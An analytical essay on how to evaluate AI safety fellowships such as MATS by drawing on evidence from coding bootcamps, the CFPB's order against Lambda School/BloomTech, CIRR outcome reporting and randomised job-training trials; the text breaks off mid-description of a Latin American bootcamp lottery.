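# What bootcamps, accelerators and research internships elsewhere can teach AI safety fellowships

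## What safety fellowships claim and why the claims are hard to test

An AI safety fellowship is a selective programme of weeks or months that trains or mentors people to do AI safety research or policy work. Researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from deceiving or harming people, and policy specialists work on how governments and companies should govern those systems. Fellows usually get a stipend, a project and regular time with someone more senior in the field. The oldest such programme, AI Safety Camp, began in 2018. By one estimate, around 20 research fellowships now produce a total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year. Organisers and funders judge the programmes largely by where alumni go afterwards, but this doesn't show how many would have got there without the fellowship. People have had the same doubt about coding bootcamps, startup accelerators and research internships for longer,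 and researchers have tested some of those programmes using lotteries, admission cutoffs or comparisons with rejected applicants.

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the best documented of the safety fellowships and places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* invites applications to a seventh cohort and describes past fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers a programme that ran from January to April, in which each fellow completed a supervised project on AI governance. AI companies also run their own programmes. Anthropic (2026) is recruiting professors, founders and senior engineers for a residency of six weeks to six months, modelled on its fellows programme and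 paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

Safety fellowships are selective. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 429 applicants for 63 places, an acceptance rate of 15%. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, one for every 18 or so. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Scoring against written criteria then cut the field to about 600, and mentors ranked the applicants who wanted to work with them. LASR Labs, a British research programme, selects applicants using a skills assessment and an interview. Because these programmes choose people who are likely to do well, we should expect their fellows to do well afterwards.

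### What the programmes publish

At least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes, and Kairos, which runs several of them, recently raised another $50 million. An audit posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 reviewed what 17 programmes had published about their results, including MATS, LASR Labs, the Horizon Fellowship (GovAI's American counterpart in policy placements) and Anthropic's fellows programme.

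"Counterpart" is a loose word there, since Horizon places people in policy jobs and GovAI's fellows do research. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, meaning non-participants whose outcomes suggest what would have happened to the fellows without the programme. Yet every programme rejects most of its applicants, and keeps their scores and contact details. Two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

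The headline numbers are mostly placement rates, meaning the share of a particular group who hold a particular kind of job by a particular date. Often one of those three parts is missing. LASR Labs has written in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it has not published a report supporting the figure. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months". It does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. The Talos Fellowship, a policy programme, gives its count (58 of 83 alumni, or 70%), but in an appeal for donations. Pivotal names places where alumni have gone, such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, but gives no total. A person who goes through several fellowships can also be counted in the figures of each.

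The audit covered only public material, and funders have information they don't publish. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving writes that survey work and many conversations suggest "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. That is some evidence, particularly where someone can describe a chain of events that began with a programme. But people now in the field are those who stayed, and it is harder to find people who took part in a programme and then drifted away, or people who entered the field without a programme's help.

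### The MATS alumni survey

MATS publishes more than most fellowships, so its figures are a fair test of what alumni surveys can show. In early to mid 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 responses, a 46% response rate. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That figure combines two rather different groups, the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems and the 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

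The response rate implies about 157 alumni, about 56 of whom are known to have been working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the 85 who did not answer were in the field, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, though alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in the form.

MATS also asked alumni what the programme had changed, and 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean only a small chance. Another 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Some individual answers were much stronger. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research group, thought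 that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

Each of these answers is a guess about what would have happened to the same people without the programme, which nobody can observe, including the person concerned. After an earlier summer programme, MATS asked scholars to rate the growth of their technical skills against a "counterfactual summer", and the average rating was 7.2 out of 10. It is hard to know what the scholars based their ratings on.

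A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their view of its influence is not "a controlled estimate". The employment figures are also inconsistent. The cohort table shows 83% to 100% of respondents at an AI safety organisation, while the written summary beneath it gives "50–80%+". Some cohorts have as few as four respondents.

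In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni told MATS that they would have taken part without a stipend. People this keen on the work seem likely to have found another way into it. If so, MATS may be taking credit for results that came from determination its fellows already had.

The figure does not prove that. Someone who would attend without a stipend may value the programme highly because it offers a mentor and colleagues they could not find elsewhere, which is consistent with a large effect as well as a small one. There may also be practical reasons. In an earlier survey, 35% of respondents would have attended without a stipend, and when Rocket and colleagues followed up with some of the alumni who had named low amounts, those alumni mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to return to, and the housing and food that MATS provides. The researchers also point out that alumni answer already knowing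 what the programme was worth to them, and that surveying alumni leaves out anyone who did not attend because the stipend was too low.

Rocket and colleagues collected more direct evidence by asking scholars at the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, before gratitude could bias their answers, what they would be doing without MATS. Of these scholars, 24% expected to be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% with one. Another 21% expected to be doing other work at a technology company, and 13% to be taking classes. So up to 37% expected to spend that winter on alignment research regardless. These answers cover only one season, and unmentored research may lead nowhere. Still, a sizeable minority had in some sense already entered the field before the programme began.

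### Selection and treatment

The treatment effect of a fellowship is the difference it makes to its participants, compared with how the same people would have fared without it. The selection effect is the part of their success that comes from who was admitted and would have appeared without the programme. A simple comparison between alumni and rejected applicants mixes the two:

observed gap = effect on participants + the gap that would have existed anyway

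Let *A* be the share of alumni who work in the field, *B* the share of those same alumni who would have worked in it without the fellowship, and *C* the share of rejected applicants who work in it. Then:

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

The first bracket is the treatment effect and the second is the selection effect. The equation always holds because *B* is subtracted once and added once. The two effects are hard to separate because surveys can measure *A* and *C* but not *B*.

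In a hypothetical programme, 80% of alumni work in AI safety, 60% would have done so without the programme, and 30% of rejected applicants do. The 50-point gap between alumni and rejected applicants is made up of 20 points of effect (80 − 60) and 30 points of selection (60 − 30). If only 35% of alumni would have entered the field without the programme, the effect would be 45 points, more than twice as large, but the published figures would still be 80% and 30%. A placement rate of 80% on its own is even weaker evidence, because it also leaves out the rate among rejected applicants (*C*).

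The selection term is probably not small. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter 2023–24 round, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. *C* can also mislead, because rejection itself may change people. Yale EA, a university effective altruism group, suspected that applicants it had rejected from its own fellowship were less likely to want to get involved afterwards, and saw little sense in measuring their engagement. If rejection discourages people, it widens the gap without making the fellows any better off.

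### Four ways to estimate the missing number

Every serious evaluation design is an attempt to estimate *B*. The most direct is an admission lottery, in which a programme with more qualified applicants than places chooses among them at random. Winners and losers are then alike on average, in motivation as well as in test scores, so the losers' outcomes show what the winners' would have been without an offer. The usual result is an intent-to-treat estimate, which measures the effect of being offered a place, whether or not applicants attend or finish. If an offer raises the share working in the field by 18 points and nine winners in ten attend, the effect on those who attend is about 20 points, provided the offer had no effect on those who didn't attend.

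Lotteries go wrong mainly when the groups are small or when losers get similar training anyway. If 80% of 60 winners and 60% of 60 losers end up in the field, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 16 points either way. With 15 people in each group it is about 32 points, and the study could easily miss a real effect. Losers may also reapply or join another programme. LASR Labs tells its applicants about similar programmes, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. A lottery therefore measures the value of one fellowship over the next best option, which may be another fellowship.

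A regression discontinuity compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with the near misses just below it. It needs no random draw because a difference of a point or two on a score is mostly luck. The analyst plots later outcomes against application scores and fits one line on each side of the cutoff. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect. The method needs many applicants close to the cutoff, and it fails if reviewers adjust scores to admit candidates they favour. MATS has no single cutoff, because mentors choose for themselves; in winter 2023–24 their acceptance rates ran from 2.6% to 33%. The estimate also applies only to borderline applicants, whereas Rocket and colleagues believe that most of the programme's expected impact comes from its most promising applicants, who are far from the cutoff. The audit nevertheless proposes a study of this kind, pooled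 across programmes.

Some evaluators compare fellows with people who were offered a place and declined it. Both groups passed the same selection, which removes much of the problem with using rejected applicants. But people's reasons for declining can bias the comparison. Someone who turns down a fellowship for a job at a safety organisation will count as having succeeded without it, and if most of the group did this, the programme will look useless. Someone who declines because they have lost interest in the subject will make the programme look more effective than it is. Unless evaluators know why people declined, they can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low. The number of people who decline is also usually small.

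Matching compares participants with non-participants who have similar recorded characteristics, such as degree, test score and past publications. It is cheap, and an evaluator can do it years later from public profiles, but it doesn't account for differences that the records leave out. Some applicants with perfect programming scores did not get into MATS, so the mentors must have selected on something else. An evaluator who matched on the score alone would credit the fellowship with the effects of whatever the mentors had noticed. The records also leave out motivation. Two people with the same degree and publications can differ greatly in how much they want to work on AI safety, and the one who applied is probably more motivated. Adding more variables helps only if they capture that difference.

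### Whether someone else would have done the job

Even a perfect estimate of *B* would cover only what happened to the fellows. A funder who wants more or better AI safety work also needs to know who would otherwise have filled their jobs. Displacement occurs when a participant gains by taking a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. In the invented programme, 20 of every 100 fellows are in the field because of the fellowship. If 15 of them hold jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have taken, the field has gained five people.

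Displacement can also distort the results of a lottery. Suppose 60 winners and 60 losers compete for a fixed number of jobs, and 36 from each group would have found one without the programme. The fellowship raises the number of winners with jobs to 48, entirely at the losers' expense, so the number of losers with jobs falls to 24. The evaluator finds that 80% of winners and 40% of losers have jobs. That difference is real, but 72 people work in the field with or without the programme.

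How common displacement is depends on how scarce good candidates are. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes organisations that receive 300 to 500 applications for a post and so turn away many people as capable as the one they hire. That would make displacement severe, although a large number of applications doesn't show that the runner-up was as good as the person hired. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material collected in April 2026, points to a scarcity of senior people but warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable. If senior people are the scarce ones, a fellowship that mainly produces junior researchers is training people for the roles that others could most easily fill.

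How a fellowship helps also matters. In the 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often named greater research or technical skill as a benefit, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger résumé, 24 for professional connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. Part of the benefit is certification, because being selected is itself a signal to employers or funders, apart from anything the fellow learned. Certification is a real gain for the fellow and belongs in the treatment effect. It helps the field less if it only moves one qualified person ahead of another, though it may help an employer find the better of the two.

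Alumni who found organisations are a different case because they create jobs instead of competing for them. If the respondent who credited MATS with Apollo Research's existence is right, that one outcome could outweigh many displaced hires. Evidence about ordinary hires has to come from employers, and hardly anyone has collected it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has come closest, noting that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. That figure doesn't show how good the employer's next choice was.

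## Coding bootcamp placement rates and the case of Lambda School

A coding bootcamp is an intensive course, usually three or four months long, that tries to turn adults with little or no experience into employable programmers. Bootcamps appeared in the early 2010s, and their main selling point was a job at the end. They often choose students for their interest and motivation instead of their qualifications, as Miltner, Kadar-Satat and colleagues note in *Who's coding?* (2026), a study of British bootcamps. That makes them less selective than safety fellowships. But bootcamps have advertised placement rates for longer, and regulators, auditors and researchers have had time to investigate some of their claims.

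A course can cost $20,000 or more, and many people who want to change careers can't pay that upfront. Some schools therefore offered income-share agreements, under which students paid nothing at first and later owed a share of their earnings. Lambda School, a bootcamp founded in San Francisco in 2017, financed most of its students this way. Graduates who earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job owed 17% of their pre-tax income each month, until they had made 24 payments or paid $30,000. They owed nothing in months when they earned less, and the obligation ended after five years. A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $850 a month and $20,400 in total, slightly more than the $20,000 the school charged students who paid upfront. Anyone earning more than about $88,000 would reach the $30,000 cap.

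Such an agreement is attractive because the school seems to share the risk. Lambda School promised in its marketing, "We don't get paid until you do". If that had been true, applicants would have had some reason to trust the school even without checking its placement rate.

### The order against BloomTech

Lambda School renamed itself BloomTech in 2022. In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal law on consumer lending, issued an order against the company and its chief executive, Austen Allred. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), the school advertised between 2017 and 2019 that 86% of its students found jobs within six months, and from 2019 advertised rates of at least 71%. It privately reported a rate closer to 50% to investors. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred also tweeted that one cohort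 had reached 100%, and later acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

These figures cover different periods and probably use different definitions, so the gap between 86% and 30% doesn't precisely measure the exaggeration. The 30% is an early figure, since some of the 2020 graduates had been looking for work for only a few months. It is fairer to compare the 71% to 86% that applicants saw with the roughly 50% that investors saw. The CFPB described the methods behind the investor figures as more accurate but did not explain how the school had arrived at 86%.

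The company seems to have known about the problem. Its own memos from as early as 2018 described the company as "unable to place students at scale". It acknowledged internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them in qualifying jobs.

This could work because the school sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. Graduates who completed their payments paid about $24,000 on average. Suppose the school keeps 100 agreements and each student pays either $24,000 or nothing. It collects $1.2 million if 50 students pay but only $720,000 if 30 do, so it has a strong reason to help them find work. If it instead sells all 100 agreements for $8,500 each, it collects $850,000 before anyone has graduated and earns nothing more, however many students later pay. The CFPB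 found that early sales brought in far more revenue than repayments on the agreements the school still held.

Investors could still have pressured the school by paying less for later agreements when earlier graduates failed to find work. But that pressure is slower and weaker than the kind the school advertised, and it does little for students who have already signed. Students also carried risks that the school had told them did not exist. A single missed payment put a student in default, and the rest of the $30,000 then became due immediately.

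BloomTech and Allred settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the CFPB never had to prove them at a hearing. The settlement permanently bans the company from consumer lending and bans Allred from student lending for ten years. According to the CFPB's announcement, BloomTech also had to stop collecting from graduates who had not held a qualifying job in the past year, drop the finance charge for some others, and let current students withdraw without penalty. Allred was fined $100,000. BloomTech, which had issued more than 11,000 income-share agreements, was fined $64,235, reduced from $5 million because it could not pay the full amount.

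### How to inflate a placement rate

A school can advertise a rate of 86% without inventing any jobs. Suppose that 100 people enrol at a bootcamp and 80 finish. The school counts 65 of the graduates as looking for work and leaves out the other 15, who have started a degree, gone back to an old employer or given up. It surveys the 65, and 50 answer, of whom 43 have work. Those 43 people can produce four different placement rates:

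| Group the school divides by | People | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Job-seeking graduates who answered | 50 | 86% |
| All job-seeking graduates | 65 | 66% |
| All graduates | 80 | 54% |
| Everyone who enrolled | 100 | 43% |

Each exclusion has a reasonable defence. A graduate who has started a degree is not looking for a job, and a school can't report on people it can't reach. But people without jobs are more likely to be excluded at each step, because they are more likely to drop out, stop looking or ignore the survey. The 43% is the lowest rate consistent with the survey, because some of the people who left early or did not answer may be working as programmers. Among job-seeking graduates, the true rate is between 66% and 89%, depending on how many of the 15 who did not answer have work.

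The school can also define employment broadly. If five of the 43 have part-time jobs or short contracts, and the school has hired another four as teaching assistants, only 34 have the kind of job that most applicants probably have in mind. Jobs at the school are especially easy to abuse, because the school can hire graduates shortly before the count and let them go afterwards.

The bootcamp Practicum advertises that 87% of its graduates find a technology job within six months. The figures in its *Outcomes Report 2022* come from a survey of 1,613 alumni who "reported working in a field relevant to their training". Taken literally, this wording excludes everyone who had not found such work, so the survey could show only how quickly the successful graduates had found it.

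Another method is to report only a good cohort. Codesmith, a bootcamp that publishes unusually detailed figures, reported an average placement rate of 80.1% for the first half of 2022, but its individual cohorts ranged from 65% to 95%. Advertising only the 95% would be misleading, even though the figure is real. Allred used the most extreme form of this method when he cited a cohort of one student.

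### An attempt at honest reporting

Some bootcamps tried to fix this themselves. In March 2017 a group of schools, reviewers and funders formed the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR). Skills Fund, which lends to bootcamp students, led the effort, and the review site Course Report joined, according to Campus Technology's *Largest Coalition of Coding Bootcamps to Publish Data on Job Outcomes* (2017).

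CIRR's standard deals with most of the methods above. Member schools must account for every student who stays past the deadline for withdrawing without penalty. They report how many graduate on time and how many take full-time jobs in the field, and they separately list part-time work, short contracts, jobs in other fields and jobs at the school. SwitchUp's *CIRR and Bootcamps* explains that schools must also ask students on the first day what they intend to do after the course. This stops a school from deciding afterwards that its unemployed graduates were never looking for work. An outside auditor checks the results.

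The first results covered students who attended in the first half of 2016. Campus Technology's *92 Percent of Coding Bootcamp Students Graduate On Time* (2017) gives averages of 92% for graduation, 80% for placement in the field and $70,412 for starting salary. If the 80% refers to graduates, about 74% of those who enrolled found a job in the field. That is a good result, but the schools had volunteered to publish, and a school with poor results had little reason to join them. Independent checks had not started either, and Epicodus, a member school, said they would begin with the 2017 graduates.

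Codesmith's report on 732 people who graduated from its full-time remote course in 2022 shows how the standard works in practice. Of those in the count, 37.8% had a job in the field after 90 days, 70.1% after 180 days and 81.0% after 360 days. At that point, 12.2% were still looking, and the school could not contact 5.5%. Part-time, freelance and short contract work made up 1.2 percentage points of the 81.0%, and the school had hired 2.8% of the graduates itself. The report also labels one number "canonical", and the school must display it more prominently than any other in its advertising.

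The 81.0% still leaves out some of the students who enrolled. About 5% did not graduate within one and a half times the length of the course, and the figure also appears to exclude the 3.3% of graduates who had not intended to look for a job in the field. Including both groups would lower the rate to roughly 74%. The difference is modest, and readers can calculate it because the school published the numbers they need.

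Complete reporting is difficult. CIRR promises on its home page, *Your future. Your investment. Your right to know*, that members report "100% of student outcomes". According to Codesmith's *Against the Odds* (2025), only 55.8% of the following year's full-time graduates reported their jobs and salaries directly to the school. Staff checked LinkedIn for the rest where they could. An online profile can easily make someone look employed, so staff had to filter out open-source projects that graduates had listed as work experience.

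The standard has also changed. For 2022–23, CIRR's *Real Data From Schools Committed to Transparency* allowed schools to report at either 180 or 360 days, as a step towards covering a full year. A longer period is more informative when hiring is slow, but it also produces a higher placement rate. Codesmith's 12-month rate fell by 11 points between its 2022 and 2023 graduates. A reader who overlooked the change of period would miss the fall, because the rate was 70.1% at 180 days for 2022 graduates and 70.1% within 12 months for 2023 graduates.

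CIRR never covered more than part of the industry, and schools outside it could choose their own definitions. SwitchUp counted 11 member schools at one stage, including Codesmith, Tech Elevator and the Turing School of Software and Design. The field was already crowded in 2017, when Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* reported a rise in closures. Today CIRR's *Make data-driven education decisions* lists only three schools, including Codesmith and a bootcamp for veterans and military families. The same page warns applicants about placement rates that exclude students still looking for work or include temporary jobs at the school, but almost no other bootcamp has a CIRR report for them to consult.

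### What an audit leaves out

Codesmith presented its 2023 results as proof that its model was working. An auditor can confirm that 70% of graduates found programming jobs, but not how many would have found one without the course. A school that taught nothing could report a high audited placement rate if it admitted people who were about to become programmers anyway.

Some bootcamp students seem to have relevant experience before they enroll. In Codesmith's report on its 2022 graduates, 8.7% of the job titles were "Senior Software Engineer". A 100-day course is unlikely to take beginners to that level, so many of these graduates had probably already worked in software or a related field. In its account of the 2023 results, Codesmith says that many of its part-time students already work in related technical jobs or have more years of experience.

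The British evidence is similar. Miltner and colleagues surveyed people who had attended private coding and data science bootcamps, collecting the last responses in August 2022. Of their 193 respondents, 71% already had a degree and half had some experience of the subject before they enrolled. About 84% completed the course, and 73% of the 116 who then looked for a job found one. The figure was 79% for people with previous experience and 68% for those without, but in so small a sample that difference could easily be due to chance.

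The difference by income was much larger. More than 90% of job-seekers in the two highest income bands found work, compared with 25% in the lowest. Miltner and colleagues suggest that people with savings can give more time to the course and to a demanding job search. That is plausible, but respondents answered after enrolling, and many after finishing. Unless they gave their earnings from before the course, some may have been in the lowest band because they had not found a job.

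The survey is weak evidence about bootcamps as a whole. Nobody has a list of British bootcamp students to sample from, so the researchers recruited through schools' alumni networks, social media advertising and word of mouth, and they could not calculate a response rate. The 73% also leaves out people who found a job before the course ended, so excluding people who were not job-seeking may have made the result look worse here. The study does show that even courses without competitive entry can attract people who are unusually well placed to succeed. This selection problem is likely to be greater for a safety fellowship that accepts one applicant in 18.

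Asking graduates whether a course helped does not show how much difference it made. In a 2020 survey by Course Report, 79% of 3,000 bootcamp graduates said their course had helped them get a technology job, and their pay had risen by an average of 56%. The Star's *Should you still learn to code in an AI world?* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, uses these results as evidence that bootcamps worked. But people often enrol when they are out of work or stuck in a bad job, and many would have been earning more a year or two later without the course. To estimate the effect of the course, researchers need a comparison group, as in the randomised trials of job training.

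### When the jobs disappeared

Placement rates also depend on how many employers are hiring. Dan Pickett, the founder of Launch Academy in Boston, paused its courses indefinitely in May 2024 because the placement rate, once as high as 90%, had fallen below 60%. Weaker hiring probably explains much of that drop, since job postings for software developers had fallen by 56% in five years, and by 67% for developers without experience.

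Codesmith's figures show the same pattern. Its placement rate was 80.1% for graduates from the first half of 2022 and 70.1% for those from the whole year. If the two figures are comparable, the rate for the second half must have been around 60%. The median salary also fell, from $120,000 for 2022 graduates to $110,000 for 2023 graduates. Selection and teaching may have changed a little over this period, but the job market changed far more.

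A strong job market can raise a placement rate, but it doesn't guarantee a high one. BloomTech's rate was about 30% in early 2021, during the pandemic surge in hiring of programmers. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) dates the peak in job postings to early 2022.

By the mid-2020s, some bootcamp graduates were struggling to find work. Florencio Rendon, a construction worker and army veteran, completed a course at Fullstack Academy in 2023 and got no interviews. The Star's *From bootcamp to bust* (2025) describes a would-be software engineer in the United States who had applied for more than 600 jobs in about 50 weeks. People with much longer training now struggle too. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%, and philosophy and art history graduates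 now have higher employment rates.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Postings peaked before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies laid off many workers after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Universities and bootcamps had also trained many programmers for the boom, and bootcamps were already closing in 2017 because there were too many of them.

But a general slump doesn't obviously explain why hiring fell so much more for beginners than for everyone else. Northeastern University's *Big tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it* cites a 2026 report by the investment firm SignalFire on 12 large technology companies. Their entry-level hiring was about 65% below its 2019 level, while their hiring of engineers was down only 11%. Entry-level hiring at early-stage startups fell by roughly 76%, but they hired 7% more engineers in 2025 than in 2019.

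Matt Beane, who studies new programmers at five large corporations, has seen how AI can cause this. Senior developers sometimes find it easier to generate code with an AI tool and correct it themselves than to give the task to a junior colleague. The beginner then loses work that would have given them the experience employers want. Beane was describing the tools of 2024, and AI has since taken on much larger programming tasks. AI probably does not explain the whole gap, since employers also tend to prefer experienced people when they have plenty of applicants, but it does explain why a recovery in technology hiring might not bring the old bootcamp jobs back.

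Some schools have moved into other subjects. Fullstack Academy started a 26-week bootcamp in AI and machine learning, and several universities now put their names on AI certificates. However, a university's name does little to protect students. Butrymowicz (2026), in *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt*, investigated a cybersecurity bootcamp that shut down abruptly despite the support of respected colleges.

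Northeastern University's account suggests that software companies already want fewer people who need months of supervision. Safety organisations may come to want the same if AI agents take over the more routine parts of alignment research. Fellowships would then have to teach junior researchers to choose problems and check the agents' work without the simpler projects through which people have usually learned these skills.

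## LaunchCode and the randomised trials of job training

An audited placement rate still lacks a comparison group, and only a few researchers have tried to find one for coding courses. Most of the American evidence comes from LaunchCode, a non-profit founded in 2013 that charges its students nothing. Its main course, LC101, has 20 weeks of evening classes and takes about 15 hours a week. Applicants must want a career that involves coding, have enough time to study, and do well enough in a test of problem solving and critical thinking. LaunchCode tries to place those who finish in paid apprenticeships of 12 to 52 weeks with local employers, and part of what the employers pay for the apprentices covers the cost of the course.

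Two studies compare the applicants LaunchCode accepted with those it rejected. The earlier one, *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility* (Jabbari, Chun and colleagues), was not published until 2025. It combined exam scores with a survey of roughly 1,000 applicants and found that accepted applicants earned more and were more likely to work in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The apprenticeship seemed to account for most of the gain.

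*Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes* (Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) replaced the survey with income and employment records from a credit bureau, which also cover people who would never fill in a questionnaire. LaunchCode supplied 14,022 names, and the bureau had usable records for about 70% of them. Excluding two newer courses and anyone without complete records for the next 48 months left 2,141 people. The estimated effects of admission are below, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

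| Months after the course began | Annual income | Employment in STEM (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −$4,365 (± 4,371) | −2.6 (± 4.5) |
| 12 | −$1,205 (± 5,502) | −3.5 (± 6.1) |
| 24 | +$3,691 (± 7,220) | −5.5 (± 7.3) |
| 36 | +$6,645 (± 8,524) | −7.8 (± 8.0) |
| 48 | +$8,831 (± 10,407) | −6.3 (± 8.6) |

The gain of $8,831 is large for people who had earned about $13,000 a year before applying, but it is very uncertain. Jabbari and colleagues call it significant at the 10% level, but it is not significant at the more usual 5% level. A version of the analysis that kept more people gave a gain of $9,858, which is just significant at the 5% level.

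Jabbari and colleagues may have found no gain in STEM jobs because of how they defined them. The credit bureau recorded each employer's industry but not what the person did there, so the researchers counted a job as STEM if the employer was in "professional, scientific, and technical services". This definition leaves out a programmer at a bank but includes a receptionist at a law firm. The earlier survey measured whether people worked in a STEM profession, which is closer to what LaunchCode trains them for.

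### What exam scores can show

Accepted applicants differ from rejected ones in many ways, so both studies used the exam score as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing a person's chance of admission. The researchers first predicted each applicant's chance of admission from the score and background characteristics. They then checked whether people with a higher predicted chance later earned more, after adjusting for earlier income, age, education and similar factors.

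The result is causal only if the score affects later income solely by changing who gets in. That is a demanding assumption, because a test of problem solving also measures an ability that employers pay for. Suppose LaunchCode admits 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers, and the high scorers later earn $3,000 more. The method attributes all of the $3,000 to the 40-percentage-point difference in admission, which makes admission worth $7,500 (3,000 ÷ 0.4). If the high scorers would have earned $2,000 more anyway, only $1,000 is due to the programme, and the true effect of admission is $2,500 (1,000 ÷ 0.4), a third of the estimate.

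Jabbari and colleagues reply that most applicants have only moderate scores, and that a moderate score would not get anyone a technology job without the course. This is reasonable for technology jobs but less convincing for income, since problem solving is useful in many occupations. They also report a statistical test of the instrument, but it checks whether admission is related to other causes of success and can't show that the score has no effect of its own.

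Some of the results support them. Among people who had reached the same stage of the programme, exam scores did not predict income after 48 months. But that comparison has its own problem, because a low scorer who completes an apprenticeship probably has other strengths. The timing is also inconclusive. An early loss followed by a growing gain is what we would expect if people gave up working hours to study, took a low-paid apprenticeship and then moved into better careers. But more able people's incomes also tend to grow faster as their careers develop, with or without a course.

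A regression discontinuity at the pass mark would need a weaker assumption, and Jabbari and colleagues recommend one for future work with larger samples.

The evidence that the apprenticeship matters most is weaker still. To separate its effect from that of the course, the researchers weighted the applicants so that those who reached different stages had similar recorded characteristics. After 48 months, people who had finished only the course earned $3,375 more than similar rejected applicants, and those who had also finished an apprenticeship earned $6,710 more. But even after weighting, apprentices averaged 71 on the exam and rejected applicants 56. The analysis adjusts for the score again, but employers also interviewed candidates and could choose the most impressive. Jabbari and colleagues accept that these figures don't establish cause.

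Interviews with 23 students and three instructors suggest how an apprenticeship could help. One student worked as an apprentice for six months, received good feedback and was then hired permanently for the same job. By then the employer had seen his work, which is better evidence than a certificate. Other students waited months for a placement or found a job themselves.

LaunchCode's full-time students were roughly five times as likely to finish the course as similar evening students, and twelve times as likely to finish an apprenticeship (Chun, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities*). But the full-time students also had success coaches, and people who can arrange their lives around a full-time course may be more determined to change careers, so the difference doesn't show that the same students would do better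 on a different timetable.

### Bootcamps with a lottery

A trial that assigns places by lottery doesn't need any assumptions about exam scores. In 2016 the World Bank and local agencies in Medellín, Colombia, ran a subsidised 12-week bootcamp for people aged 18 to 28. *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues, reports that 903 people applied and 417 met the requirements. The trial compared 120 participants, 108 of whom finished, with 161 controls. Six to seven months after the course, the researchers found no significant effect on employment, job satisfaction, job benefits, job quality or the number of people starting businesses.

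The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only a gain of at least 13 percentage points in employment or 9 points in high-quality jobs. In every version of the analysis, the published estimates for high-quality jobs are identical to those for starting a business, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The lottery also went wrong. Another 140 people turned down the places they had won, some because they had too little notice and others because the classes were too far from home. The organisers filled the gaps from a randomly ordered list of controls, and the evaluation left out those who had refused. The control group therefore still included people who would have refused a place, while the treatment group did not. Those who accepted may have been more motivated or had fewer other options, and Mulas and colleagues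 could not tell which bias was larger. An intent-to-treat estimate would have kept the refusers in the treatment group, but it would have needed a much larger sample because fewer than half of the winners attended.

The World Bank report's summary nevertheless suggests that bootcamps may improve access to high-quality jobs. The Medellín trial doesn't support that conclusion, which draws partly on interviews and discussions with students in Beirut and Nairobi, where there was no control group.

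Aramburu (2020), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, registered a later trial almost three times as large, with 803 eligible women who had applied for an oversubscribed part-time course in Buenos Aires or Bogotá. A computer chose 402 of them to receive a place and a scholarship covering most of the fees, and the other 401 were controls. The course took 170 hours over about four months. Of the women offered places, 210 received individual offers. The researchers put the other 192 in pairs with similar education and encouraged each pair to study together, to test whether having a female peer made women more likely to take up the course and learn to code.

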